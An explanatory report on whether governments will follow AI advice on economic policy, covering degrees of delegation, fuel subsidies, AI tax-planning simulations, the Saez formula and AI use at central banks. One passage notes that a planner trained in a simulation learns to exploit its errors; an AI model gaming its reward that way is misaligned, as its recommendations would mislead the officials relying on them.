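# Will governments follow AI advice on economic policy? Delegation, self-determination and democratic control

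## What it means for a government to follow AI advice

AI policy advice is an analysis, a ranking of options or a recommendation on public policy that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces wholly or mainly by itself. In economics, it may concern taxes, budgets, subsidies or interest rates. Governments have long taken policy advice from civil servants, academics, consultants and foreign lenders, and AI systems can now do much of the same work. How much control a government gives up by following AI advice depends on what kind of advice it requests and who can still reject it.

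A finance minister might receive an AI-written plan to cut fuel subsidies, which economists have often recommended. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025) was written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and advises them on policy. It estimated that holding the prices of fossil fuels and electricity below the cost of supply took $725 billion from the world's public budgets in 2024, and that the poorest fifth of households received 8 cents of each dollar. According to the paper, a government could compensate poor households with a small part of the savings. The AI's plan would therefore probably have the government raise the pump price to the market level, send cash to poorer families and keep the rest of the savings.

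Ministers who know all this still disagree. When the Iran war pushed up oil prices in 2026, Indonesia kept its subsidies. By mid-November the government had paid state energy companies Rp 415.8 trillion ($22.85 billion), compared with the Rp 338 trillion originally budgeted for the whole year, according to The Jakarta Post's *Government to maintain fuel subsidies despite rising expenditure* (2026). The finance minister, Suahasil Nazara, defended the spending as protection for people's purchasing power. A month earlier, Nigeria's finance minister, Taiwo Oyedele, had refused to bring subsidies back, even though petrol there had risen from about 830 naira a litre to about 1,400. In a speech reproduced in Naija News' *Full Text* (2026), Oyedele argued that a subsidy would end up raising prices, and pointed to Zambia, where pump prices immediately rose by about 24 percent when a suspension of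 fuel duties ended.

Both ministers quoted figures in public. Suahasil prioritized keeping prices affordable this year, while Oyedele prioritized a steady supply. An AI system would have needed someone to tell it which goal mattered more.

An AI-written plan would most likely use two techniques, large language models and reinforcement learning. A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, which also enables it to summarise documents, answer questions and draft a policy memo. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program tries an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards actions that score well. Developers often use it to finish training language models, so one product may contain both. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the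 limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses reinforcement learning to keep adjusting its taxes until inequality falls. They point out that people would still have to supply the objective, meaning the goal in measurable form, because science can only find the means to a goal.

### Five degrees of delegation

"Adopting" the subsidy plan could mean anything from quoting its tables in a speech to letting a computer set the price of petrol. We can divide that range into five degrees.

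| Degree of delegation | Example from fuel pricing | If ministers do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The system estimates how much of the petrol subsidy reaches poor households | The subsidy stays |
| List of options | The system sets out three courses with their costs: keep the subsidy, end it for mining companies, or end it for everyone and pay poor households cash | The subsidy stays |
| Single recommendation | The system proposes ending the subsidy in equal steps over twelve months | The subsidy stays |
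| Default | The system computes a new pump price each month, which applies unless the minister blocks it within five days | The price changes |
| Decision | The system sets the pump price with legal force, and no minister reviews it | The price changes |

The right-hand column shows the main break in the scale. Up to and including a recommendation, nothing happens until a person with the legal right to act does so. Under a default, the advice takes effect unless someone objects in time. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much control software developers are willing to cede to AI, divides its own five-level scale at the same point, where human sign-off goes from required to optional. Even a decision in this sense is revocable, since a legislature that gave a system the power to set prices could take that power back. But it would have to pass a law to do so, while a minister facing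 a default need only object.

A government need not delegate more to an AI system because the system is more capable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, discuss agents, which are programs that carry out a task over several steps. They argue that how far an agent acts without its user is a design choice, separate from how capable it is. A government could use the most capable model in the world only for analysis while letting a crude formula change prices.

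Some governments already use defaults in this sense, without AI. *How (Not) to Price Fuel Products*, written for the IMF by Prady, Pico-Mejia and colleagues (2026), reports that 95 of 154 economies regulated fuel prices in some way in January 2025. Some used automatic formulas. Malawi's energy regulator, for instance, uses one that changes the retail price when the cost of landing fuel in the country moves by more than 5 percent. The record of such formulas gives some idea of how consistently governments follow a default.

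Governments often do not keep to automatic fuel-pricing formulas. Kojima (2013) reviewed 65 countries for the World Bank and found that more than two-fifths had frozen petrol or diesel prices for months or years, including some that had only recently adopted automatic pricing. When oil prices surged in 2022, people in at least 37 countries protested or went on strike for cheaper fuel, and 41 governments froze prices, according to the World Bank's *Global Landscape of Fuel Subsidies & Price Controls* (2025). In April 2026, Pakistan's cabinet changed its formula instead. Rana (2026) reported in *IMF endorses diesel pricing formula* that the old formula would have put diesel at Rs480 a litre that week. The petroleum minister announced a price of about Rs380.

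Ministers might overrule an AI default less readily than they stepped in on fuel prices. Drivers see the price of fuel at the pump, but hardly anybody would notice if a tax allowance for machinery, or a rule on how much capital banks must hold, changed slightly each quarter. Street protests like those that pushed governments to intervene on fuel might therefore never happen.

### A recommendation is not a decision

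Much public argument about AI in government skips the middle of the scale, where officials take advice from AI but still make the decisions. A commentary of July 2026, The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the AI-Raj* (2026), asks what would happen if AI replaced politicians. Researchers also study the extreme case. The survey experiment *Ad Machina* surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States in the summer of 2024 on delegating government decisions to AI, with the hypothesis that support would rise when the opposing party held power. But a voter who rejects rule by algorithm may have no objection to a minister who reads an AI-written memo, argues with officials about it and then decides. Official titles add to the confusion. The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system an advisory seat at its cabinet, and Albania has named one a minister.

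*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) draws a rougher but useful distinction between government "by" algorithms and government "with" algorithms. Government "by" algorithms hands much of the decision to the system, as when policing software allocates patrols. In government "with" algorithms, people still decide, as when planners use software to model the effects of a scheme before deliberating.

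A government can act against advice even when the adviser is lending it money. In October 2026, during a lending programme with Pakistan, the IMF called for a prompt end to the country's fuel support scheme. The finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, said the discounts would continue and claimed he had not been told of the IMF's objections, according to UA.News' *Pakistan's finance minister says fuel subsidies will continue* (2026).

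People also make the opposite mistake of treating a recommendation as harmless because a minister signs it. A list of options may shape the outcome more than an outright recommendation, which at least lets ministers see which course they are being steered towards. If the software leaves out the option of ending the subsidy only for mining companies, that option will be ruled out without any minister having seen it.

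### Who makes economic policy, and where advice enters

In a typical state, four bodies share the work of making economic policy. The finance ministry forecasts revenue, drafts the budget and designs taxes. The cabinet, or the president in a presidential system, settles disputes between ministries and turns a draft into government policy. The legislature passes taxes and spending into law. The central bank sets interest rates, in many countries under a legal mandate that keeps ministers out of individual rate decisions. Regulators and state-owned companies often make some decisions as well, particularly in energy.

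A fuel subsidy involves several parts of government. Semafor's *DRC to extend fuel subsidy cuts for mining companies* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the IMF called for measures to cushion the oil shock in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The finance minister, Doudou Fwamba Likunde, made mining companies pay market prices for fuel and planned to do the same for telecommunications firms. Around the start of July, lawmakers adopted a revised budget of about $22 billion. The order of events does not prove that the IMF's call caused the cuts, but it does show how advice usually moves through government. A ministry receives the advice and turns it into a proposal, which the legislature sees late and as the government's own. Central bankers then have to judge how higher fuel prices will affect inflation.

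Some measures never reach the legislature. Prady and colleagues note that governments in low-income countries often add special levies to the fuel price by decree or ministerial order, which limits parliamentary oversight. An AI recommendation that a minister can enact by signing an order therefore faces fewer checks than one that needs a budget vote, even if both have the same degree on the scale above.

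Governments can also get AI advice at different stages of policymaking. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* follows AI through the whole policy cycle. At the start, AI can identify a problem that deserves attention, such as a subsidy that is going over budget. While officials are designing a policy, it can estimate who would gain and who would lose. Once the policy is running, it can speed up delivery and track the results. In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70 percent of countries had used AI to improve their internal processes and 33 percent to improve the design and implementation of policy. These figures are old for this field. The second covers both design and implementation, so the share that had used AI to help choose a policy was probably lower.

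### Two senses of self-determination

Self-determination is the right of a people, recognised in international treaties, to choose its own political status and its own economic, social and cultural development. A people is self-determining in the outward sense when no foreign power directs it, and in the inward sense when its citizens govern themselves through institutions they control. A country can have one without the other, as when a home-grown dictatorship is free of foreign direction or a democracy depends on a foreign creditor for its next budget.

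AI advice can also damage national independence and democratic control separately. Suppose an elected government rents a foreign company's model, publishes everything the model produces on fuel subsidies, and lets parliament debate it for a month. Citizens would lose no democratic control. But the supplier could alter the model, raise its price or withdraw it, and officials who had relied on it would understand their own budget less well. Tech Policy Press' *When politicians mistake AI hype for strategy* warns that European leaders who use privately owned foreign platforms risk a dependency that could weaken their policy independence.

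Suppose instead that a finance ministry builds its own model, runs it on its own computers and keeps the objective secret. This gives no foreigner leverage over the country, but voters cannot tell whether the system aims to shrink the deficit, lower petrol prices or benefit the governing party's donors. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* makes a similar point about the United States, describing AI used by supporters of deregulation as an agent of people with a partisan agenda rather than an objective analyst. It recommends electing leaders who act for the public and requiring them to disclose how they use the technology.

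Mökander and Schroeder imagine a tax system that experiments on the population, learns how people respond and uses that knowledge to shape what they do and want. If it succeeds, the voters who are supposed to judge the policy hold preferences that the policy helped to form. This thought experiment assumes a degree of delegation well beyond advice. They also see a benefit in such a system. It cannot run until somebody writes its goal down precisely, and citizens can debate a written goal more easily than the mixture of motives behind an ordinary budget. That benefit depends on the government publishing the goal, which it can refuse to do.

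### Four questions to keep apart

Whether AI can give good economic advice depends partly on technical accuracy, meaning whether its forecasts come true and policies have the effects it predicts, and partly on whose objective the system serves. Whether leaders will take the advice is a political question, and the quality of the advice may matter little. IMF reports have set out the costs of underpriced fuel since at least 2014, yet a decade later the bill for 2024 was still $725 billion. Black and colleagues themselves call full price reform politically difficult.

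Whether leaders may legally follow AI advice depends on which powers a constitution lets a minister or a central bank delegate, and to whom. A minister can usually consult anyone, but a government would probably need a statute to let a price set by an AI system take effect by default, or to give the system's output the force of law.

The last question is who governs if governments follow AI advice. A minister who approves forty AI recommendations a year without changing one still has the legal right to decide. Whether the minister decides anything in practice depends on facts that signed approvals don't show: whether officials in the ministry could have worked out an alternative, whether the legislature saw the AI's objective, and whether the government could switch the AI off and still write a budget.

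## How an AI system arrives at an economic recommendation

Before an AI system can recommend a tax rate, someone has to tell it what counts as a good result and give it an economy to test rates on. Researchers have done this in simulation since at least 2020. The technology has changed a lot since then, but the recommendation still depends on which goal and which economy people choose.

### The AI Economist

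The best-known early system, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), came from the business software company Salesforce. It used reinforcement learning at two levels. A few simulated workers learned how to earn money, while a simulated government, the "planner", learned how to tax them.

The workers live on a small grid map, where they gather wood and stone, trade with each other for coins and build houses. More skilled workers earn more coins for the same house. Each worker's score rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with effort. Without being assigned occupations, low-skilled workers settled by trial and error into gathering and selling materials, and the most skilled into buying materials and building.

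A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among everyone. The planner can see what workers own and trade but not how skilled they are, a limit that real tax authorities share. Its reward is productivity, the total number of coins earned, multiplied by equality, which is close to 0 when one worker holds nearly everything and 1 when all hold the same amount.

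Training the workers and the planner together is unstable. If the planner tries very high taxes early on, the workers learn that working doesn't pay, and after that no tax schedule scores well. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers learn in an untaxed economy first, then phased in taxes by gradually raising the maximum rate from 10 to 100 percent.

Compared with the untaxed economy, the AI's taxes reduced the workers' output from 3,285 coins to 2,907 and raised equality from 39 percent to 57 percent. Measured by output multiplied by equality, the AI's schedule scored 16 percent higher than the next-best schedule, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula, a standard tool of tax theory, computes rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax.

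The lead was smaller in later tests. In the journal version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) reported gains over the Saez formula of 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. They also tried a different social welfare function, the formula that combines everyone's well-being into one number and so determines how much each person's gains count. This one added up the workers' own scores, with more weight on poorer workers, and the gains were 8 percent and 2 percent.

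The AI could beat a formula that economists had proved optimal because their proof assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the richest builder led the builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the gatherers' incomes. In a simpler economy without trade, where the formula's assumptions hold, the AI arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula. This match is probably the best evidence for the method, because it comes from the only test in which the right answer was known beforehand.

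The choice of objective even changed the ranking of the tax schedules that people had designed. The Saez schedule always beat a version of the US federal income tax when poorer workers counted for more, but the US schedule often did better when the objective was equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that the AI Economist's ranking depends on the welfare function chosen, and on workers having no way to respond except those built into the simulation.

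Alex Trott, one of the system's developers, told MIT Technology Review (2020) that it would be amazing to make tax policy "less political and more data driven". The experiments support the hope for more data-driven policy better than the hope for less political policy, because choosing how much weight to give equality is a political decision. If the developers had doubled that weight or set it to zero, the planner would have learned different taxes.

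In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people. Groups of four online workers in the United States played a simplified game, without trading, for $5 plus a bonus of up to $10. The AI's schedule did only about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, though it beat every rival on a measure that gave poorer players more weight. People also did things that the simulated workers had not learned to do, such as blocking each other's way to the wood and stone. Zheng and colleagues declined to endorse the tax rates for any real economy, and they repeated in the 2022 version that the results are not ready for use as policy.

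### Planners built on language models

The AI Economist's planner learned from scratch, which took hundreds of millions of simulated steps. Most of its successors use a language model, which can propose a policy straight away from a description of the economy.

In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues gave a language model a description of a simulated society and a record of every policy tried so far with its score, then asked it for the next policy. Even with the small commercial models of the time, this took fewer trials than five rival methods in three different simulations. They also hid the state of the economy from the AI Economist's planner and found that it performed as well as before, so the best tax rates in that simulation could evidently stay fixed. Much of the appeal of an AI tax system lies in the idea that it would adjust to changing conditions,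 but the AI Economist's results give little support to that idea.

In the next design, the workers were language models too. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with earning power drawn from US census data. Each had a short biography; one, for example, was an entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner adjusted the seven federal tax brackets, and the workers changed their hours in response. The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93 percent compared with actual US rates. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by searching around the planner's answer, raised it by 114 percent. The Saez-style schedule did better in both of the paper's direct comparisons, although the abstract reports an improvement on Saez solutions.

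The 93 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. The welfare function divided each worker's well-being by that worker's income, so that gains to the poor counted most. Congress never set out to maximise that quantity, so it would be surprising if US rates had done well on it.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months and scored each tax system by multiplying equality by average wealth. For the first 40 months, the taxes set by the language model had no clear lead over US rates or the Saez formula. After that they scored highest, but inflation was about 8 percent, higher than under the Saez formula. A government that mainly wanted low inflation would have chosen the Saez formula from the same results.

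The TaxAgent and AI Economist simulations also differ on how taxes affect productivity. The AI Economist's workers were most productive without taxes, whereas TaxAgent's untaxed economy had the lowest productivity of all, with unemployment above 10 percent. The two projects measure productivity differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a finance minister would draw opposite conclusions from the two simulations about whether redistribution makes a country poorer.

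More recent work tries to base the simulation on real data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households on US survey records from 2014 to 2018, so that they spend and work roughly as real ones did. Standard economic equations govern how firms, banks and the government interact with these households. A language model can then test taxes in this economy before it chooses. In a scenario with a pandemic-like shock, this testing raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 10.29 percent compared with a language model that decided directly. Without the shock, the gain was 8.89 percent.

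The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and productive capital, and its spread of consumption across households overlapped with the survey data by 94.9 percent. The model was less accurate on hours worked. In the survey, 24.1 percent of the records showed no hours worked, while the model would have put only 7 percent at zero. That is a serious gap for tax advice, since one of the main things a government needs to know about a tax or benefit is how many people it will push out of work. The headline score had also changed to GDP alone, with no term for equality.

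### What changes when a chatbot gives the advice

In each of these systems, a reader can look up the objective. An official who asks a general chatbot how to reform fuel subsidies gets a recommendation with no such objective behind it. The chatbot's developers trained it to give answers that human or automated raters scored well, but they did not give it a social welfare function. Its plan will still favour some people over others. How much weight each group gets depends on how the official phrased the question and on what the model learned in training, which can vary with the country where it was built. An official who asks how to cut the cost of subsidies will probably get a different plan from one who asks how to protect poor households from higher prices.

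Small changes in wording can matter even when the objective is fixed. Karten and colleagues kept the economy, model and goal the same but removed the instruction telling their planner to settle on schedules that had already scored well. Welfare fell from 84.9 to 63.0 percent of the optimum.

Officials could write their objective into the prompt, which helps, but less than they might hope. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five AI models choose working hours for imaginary people under various tax schedules. When the models saw each option's score, their rankings matched the scores. When they got only the formula for the score, their rankings matched much less closely, and when they got only the underlying facts about hours, income, need and fatigue, their rankings hardly matched at all.

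The models also reacted differently to conflicting goals. In the main experiment, of 4,500 runs, every model chose the best-scoring option when its instructions were only to serve the worker. When the instructions added a competing aim, Claude mostly kept to the best option, while GLM tended to choose less work and GPT-mini tended to choose more. Choosing someone's hours is much simpler than advising on a national tax, so this is limited evidence, but it suggests that a ministry should have ordinary software calculate each option's score and use the language model to propose options and explain the differences.

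### One set of evidence, two top tax rates

The Saez formula shows how much can depend on an objective that nobody states. For the highest incomes it comes down to a single line:

top tax rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here *a* describes how concentrated top incomes are, with lower values meaning more concentration. *e* is how strongly reported income responds to tax. If *e* is 0.25 and people keep 10 percent more of each extra dollar, they report 2.5 percent more income. *g* is the value that society places on an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with an extra dollar for the government. Economists can estimate *a* and *e* from data, but they cannot determine from data what *g* ought to be.

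Suppose that *a* is 1.5, *e* is 0.25 and the top bracket starts at $500,000. With *a* at 1.5, people in the bracket earn an average of three times the threshold, or $1.5 million, so an average of $1 million per person is taxed at the top rate. Raising the rate by one percentage point would collect another $10,000 per person on average if their incomes stayed the same.

But they do respond, by working less or finding more deductions. At a top rate of 73 percent they keep about 27 cents of an extra dollar, and losing one of those cents cuts what they keep by 3.7 percent. Reported income then falls by a quarter of that, which comes to about $13,750 per person, and the government loses about $10,000 in tax on it, which cancels out the gain. A government that sets *g* at 0, and so cares about top earners only as a source of revenue, should stop raising the rate at 73 percent.

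At 57 percent, raising the tax rate by another percentage point would still bring in about $5,000 per top earner, after accounting for how top earners respond to the increase. It would also leave each of them $10,000 worse off. If *g* is 0.5, society counts that loss as $5,000, which offsets the revenue. A government that uses this value should therefore stop at 57 percent, even though the evidence is the same.

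| Value of a top earner's dollar (g) | Response of reported income (e) | Recommended top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

In the two middle rows, an adviser who recommends 57 percent may believe that rich people's losses matter, or may give those losses no weight and believe that rich people respond strongly to tax. A minister cannot tell which from the rate alone. Whether the losses matter is a question for voters, while how strongly rich people respond is one for economists to test. An AI system could estimate *e* better than any ministry and still have no evidence about *g*. It could at least report the value of *g* it used, which would provide the explicit goal that Mökander and Schroeder count among the benefits of optimisation.

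### Letting votes set the objective

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried basing an AI system's objective on the preferences of the people affected, an approach they called "Democratic AI" (Koster et al., 2022). People played an online investment game in which some started with more money than others. Each player decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grew before the game paid it back out. A reinforcement learning system designed a rule for dividing the fund, and its goal was to win the players' votes.

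The game is a social dilemma, in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each player is tempted to hold back. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using AI to design rules for such games, suggests that a planner can use rewards or penalties to steer players towards cooperation. The DeepMind system's rule did some of this by partly making up for unequal starting sums and penalising players who contributed little. When players voted between this rule and one designed by people, a majority chose the AI's.

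The experiment shows that an AI system can pursue a goal that no programmer wrote down as a theory of fairness. Somebody still has to make a value judgement, though, in deciding who votes and whether a bare majority is enough. When Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers elect their planner, two of the workers kept putting each other in office, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. Players in the DeepMind game could also see within minutes what a rule paid them. The effects of a real tax reform can take years to appear, and by then voters have trouble telling them apart from everything else that has happened.

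### Why success in mathematics does not carry over

In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Some of that skill is useful in economics, where such a system can derive the Saez formula, find mistakes in other people's derivations and solve models too complicated to solve by hand. It is harder to find out whether the resulting advice is good.

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a mathematical proof line by line, so an AI system can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass. Nothing comparable exists for a recommendation to raise the top tax rate to 57 percent, because nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without the increase. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that their model's answers to such what-if questions have "no observed ground truth", so they compare them with those of an established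 economic model. This can catch implausible results, but not mistakes that both models share.

In practice, the simulation takes the place of the checker, and a planner trained in it learns to do whatever it rewards. If the simulation understates unemployment or gives the rich no way to move abroad, the planner will tend to recommend taxes that exploit the error.

Economic policy also offers few cases to learn from. Mi and colleagues contrast it with video, where an AI system can learn from an abundant supply of consecutive frames. Economic records seldom show how households, firms and markets all responded to the same event, and a change in interest rates may take months or years to have its effect. Their own national data are annual figures for 2014 to 2025, which gives twelve observations of each quantity over a period that includes one pandemic.

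Even a long record may mislead, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that past statistical patterns partly reflect past policies, so a government can't rely on them to predict what a new policy will do. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) uses a fuel tax to illustrate the problem. People buy less fuel because the tax makes it more expensive. But the tax may also make them worry about the economy and save more, think about the environment, or get angry enough to join a boycott. In each case they buy even less fuel than past prices would suggest. An estimate based on years without a tax rise would miss these reactions. So would an AI system that learned about fuel demand while a subsidy was in place and then had to predict what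 would happen without it.

Zheng and colleagues claim in the 2022 version that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers keep adapting as taxes change. Within the simulation this is largely true. The workers even discovered a form of tax avoidance that nobody had programmed, alternating between high-income and low-income years to pay less overall. But they could only find tricks that the simulation allowed, and they couldn't hide income from the planner, for instance, because the designers had left out tax evasion. Real taxpayers also have accountants and lawyers, and can vote out the government that taxed them. The critique therefore still applies to behaviour that the simulation leaves out.

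A defender of AI advice can fairly reply that human economists face the same limits. Lucas criticised models built by people, decades before anyone proposed an AI tax planner. The Saez formula needs a value for *e*, which Zheng and colleagues call highly non-trivial to estimate from real economies. Human advisers also can't observe what would have happened under a different policy, and they don't always declare the values they bring to their advice. On this view, AI advice only has to be better than the advice governments already get.

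There is some evidence on how AI compares with economists, at least in forecasting, where predictions can be checked later. Mi and colleagues started their AI-based model in 2014 and ran it alongside their own version of a model that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999. Over 2020 to 2024, the AI-based model was much closer to the actual level of consumption and somewhat closer to the actual level of output. The older model was slightly better on yearly growth in both. Neither model predicted the slump of 2020. These results give little reason to think that AI forecasts worse than economists do, though a single model from 1999 is a weak benchmark.

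The reply is weaker on explanation. An economist can defend the Saez formula step by step, and an opponent can say which step is wrong. Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot give an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules their system learned, because the simulated economies are too complex. A language model will readily generate reasons for its recommendation, but a minister would still need a way to tell whether those reasons produced it.

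When advice fails, advisers can also blame the government for not following it strictly enough. Castañeda and Guerrero tested this claim in a simulation of governments that divide a budget among officials, some of them corrupt. Following recommendations strictly helped, but their content mattered more, particularly whether they took into account how officials and governments adapt over time. An AI adviser's supplier could make the same claim after a failed reform, and the government would struggle to disprove it without a second country for comparison.

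## How AI analysis reaches finance ministries and central banks

Central banks and finance ministries already use AI, mostly for narrower tasks than designing a tax schedule, such as checking data, forecasting inflation and summarising documents. Its effect on policy depends on when officials use it during the long preparation for a decision.

In the United States, the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) set the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Before each meeting, staff economists turn the latest data into forecasts and alternative scenarios and brief the members, who also talk to each other in private. At the meeting, members give prepared statements, debate, and vote on a rate that the chair proposes. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) reports that members have usually come to support the chair's proposal well before the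 vote. Fewer than 6 percent of the votes cast between 1978 and 2023 were dissents. Because most of the persuading happens before the vote, the staff's forecasts matter most in the preceding weeks.

Budgets take a similar route. In Britain, departments bid for money from the Treasury, the country's finance ministry. The Institute for Government's *What is a spending review?* explains that the Treasury's spending teams lead in advising ministers on how to divide it. Ministers then negotiate, the cabinet settles the totals, and parliament votes on the spending.

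### From data to forecast

Much of the AI in central banks is used at the start of this route. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes such uses in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 group of large economies. Some programs pick out suspicious entries in large data sets for experts to review. Others use news articles or card spending to estimate the current state of the economy before official figures arrive. One sorts social media messages about prices by whether they point to higher or lower inflation, and uses the daily balance to measure people's inflation expectations.

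In a survey from late 2024, 33 percent of central banks were discussing AI for internal use extensively and 62 percent moderately, but this does not mean they rely on it. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes the use of language models and similar tools as often still experimental and notes that older statistical methods sometimes suit a forecasting job better. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, by Chapman, Desai and colleagues at the Bank of Canada (2026), lists research on prices, credit and job adverts, but says that most of it makes little intensive use of AI beyond statistical forecasting and text analysis.

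### The European Central Bank's inflation model

*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the European Central Bank (ECB) has used in preparing its interest rate decisions since the end of 2022. The model forecasts euro area inflation from 60 indicators of expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions.

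The model is a quantile regression forest, a collection of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. Each tree sorts past periods into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether wages were growing faster than 4 percent and, if so, whether firms expected to raise their prices. To make a forecast, the program runs today's figures through every tree and collects the past periods that fall into the same groups. The inflation that followed those periods gives a range of possible outcomes and the likelihood of each.

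Suppose core inflation, which excludes energy and food, was below 2.2 percent after 16 percent of the comparable periods and above 2.8 percent after another 16 percent. The model's central range is then 2.2 to 2.8 percent. If the ECB's staff project 2.2 percent, their figure is at the bottom of the range, and the economists report an "upside risk", meaning that inflation could well turn out higher than projected.

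In most standard models, a given rise in wages always has the same effect on prices. A random forest can capture that wages affect prices more in some conditions than in others. But it builds its forecasts from past outcomes, so it is least useful in a shock unlike any in its data.

In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range lay mostly or entirely above the staff projections, and core inflation was indeed 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projections were more accurate when they were nearer the middle of the range. These results are good, but they cover only four quarters, and two of the economists who reported them helped develop the model.

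ECB staff use this model as one input when they forecast short-term inflation and judge the risks around that forecast, alongside conventional models, market-based analysis and a survey of staff judgement. An error of 0.2 percentage points could still matter. Under the Taylor rule, a textbook formula for interest rates, the rate rises by 0.3 points when inflation is 0.2 points higher, which is slightly more than the usual quarter-point move. But the Governing Council looks further ahead than one quarter and is unlikely to react so mechanically, so the model's effect on rates is probably much smaller.

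### The Bank of England and the Bundesbank

How the Bank of England uses AI is less clear. Dunn (2026) says in one sentence of *The silent coup*, a long article on AI in British government, that the bank uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. The BIS report describes one relevant project, in which economists at the bank trained a neural network to divide services inflation into parts due to past inflation, expectations, spare capacity in the economy and prices from abroad. The split matters for policy because a central bank may wait out a rise in import prices but will be quicker to raise rates if people have come to expect inflation.

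Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has a model called MILA that evaluates the public communications of euro area central banks (Cingari, 2026, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*). Markets react to a central banker's choice of words, so checking a president's speech with a tool like this could catch an unintended hint of a rate rise. Such checks would change how the bank explains its policy more than the policy itself.

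### A simulated Federal Reserve

Kazinnik and Sinclair, of Stanford and George Washington University, had twelve AI agents play the voting members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee at its July 2025 meeting. Each agent ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and received a member's biography and recent speeches, along with economic data and news. The agents each proposed an interest rate, debated with the others and voted. For comparison, the researchers put the same opening opinions through a statistical model of voting that didn't include debate.

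The target range for the interest rate was then 4.25 to 4.50 percent. Although all the agents had the same data, their opening proposals ran from 4.20 to 4.62 percent. After the debate they agreed unanimously on 4.42 percent, compared with 4.38 percent in the statistical model, so neither method would have changed the range. The real committee also left it unchanged, but not unanimously, as governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman voted for a cut.

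The researchers then added political pressure, modelled on President Trump's attacks on the chair, Jerome Powell. They lowered the rate the chair proposed, removed the extra weight given to the chair's vote, and added a penalty for members who voted for higher rates, because a new chair might hold those votes against them. The average rate hardly changed, but the agent playing Waller dissented in 88 percent of the simulated meetings, partly because the researchers had assumed a 90 percent chance that Waller would be the next chair.

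A later version of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) reports that the simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change at 91 percent of 218 Federal Reserve meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Always predicting no change would have been right 66 percent of the time, because the Federal Reserve moved its rate at only 74 of the meetings. At those 74, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a simple Taylor rule.

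The GPT model could often recall past decisions when asked, but its errors were about as small for meetings after its training data ended in October 2023, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. But the agents also read the members' speeches and the financial news, which often reveal a decision in advance, so some of the predictions' accuracy should be attributed to the Federal Reserve's own signals.

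In further experiments, a president who privately demanded a particular rate from the chair achieved nothing, because the other members outvoted the chair. A public demand moved the members' own preferred rates by about a tenth of what the president asked for. Discussion made the committee's forecasts no better than a simple average of the members' views, but it did produce agreement. Dissent rose by about 40 percent when the researchers removed the discussion. If real committees behave like this, debate would seldom correct a mistake in a briefing that every member had read.

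The project also shows what such a mistake might look like. Its agents received an AI-written version of the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's summary of business conditions in its twelve regional districts. An excerpt from the July 2025 Dallas report begins with Texas tax figures for March, then describes a new steel plant in Ascension Parish. A busy reader would be unlikely to notice that the parish is in southern Louisiana, which belongs to the Atlanta district.

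The simulation is a research project, not a Federal Reserve tool, but central bankers have taken an interest in it. The researchers thank participants at a meeting of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee for comments. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an ECB economist, gave a presentation at the ECB, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, on whether deliberation leads to different interest rates than a rules-based vote.

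### What AI did in Britain's 2025 Spending Review

The British government's June 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29. Press reports said the government used AI to show ministers the trade-offs between budgets and to analyse departments' bids. The evidence for the first use is weak, though it is better for the second.

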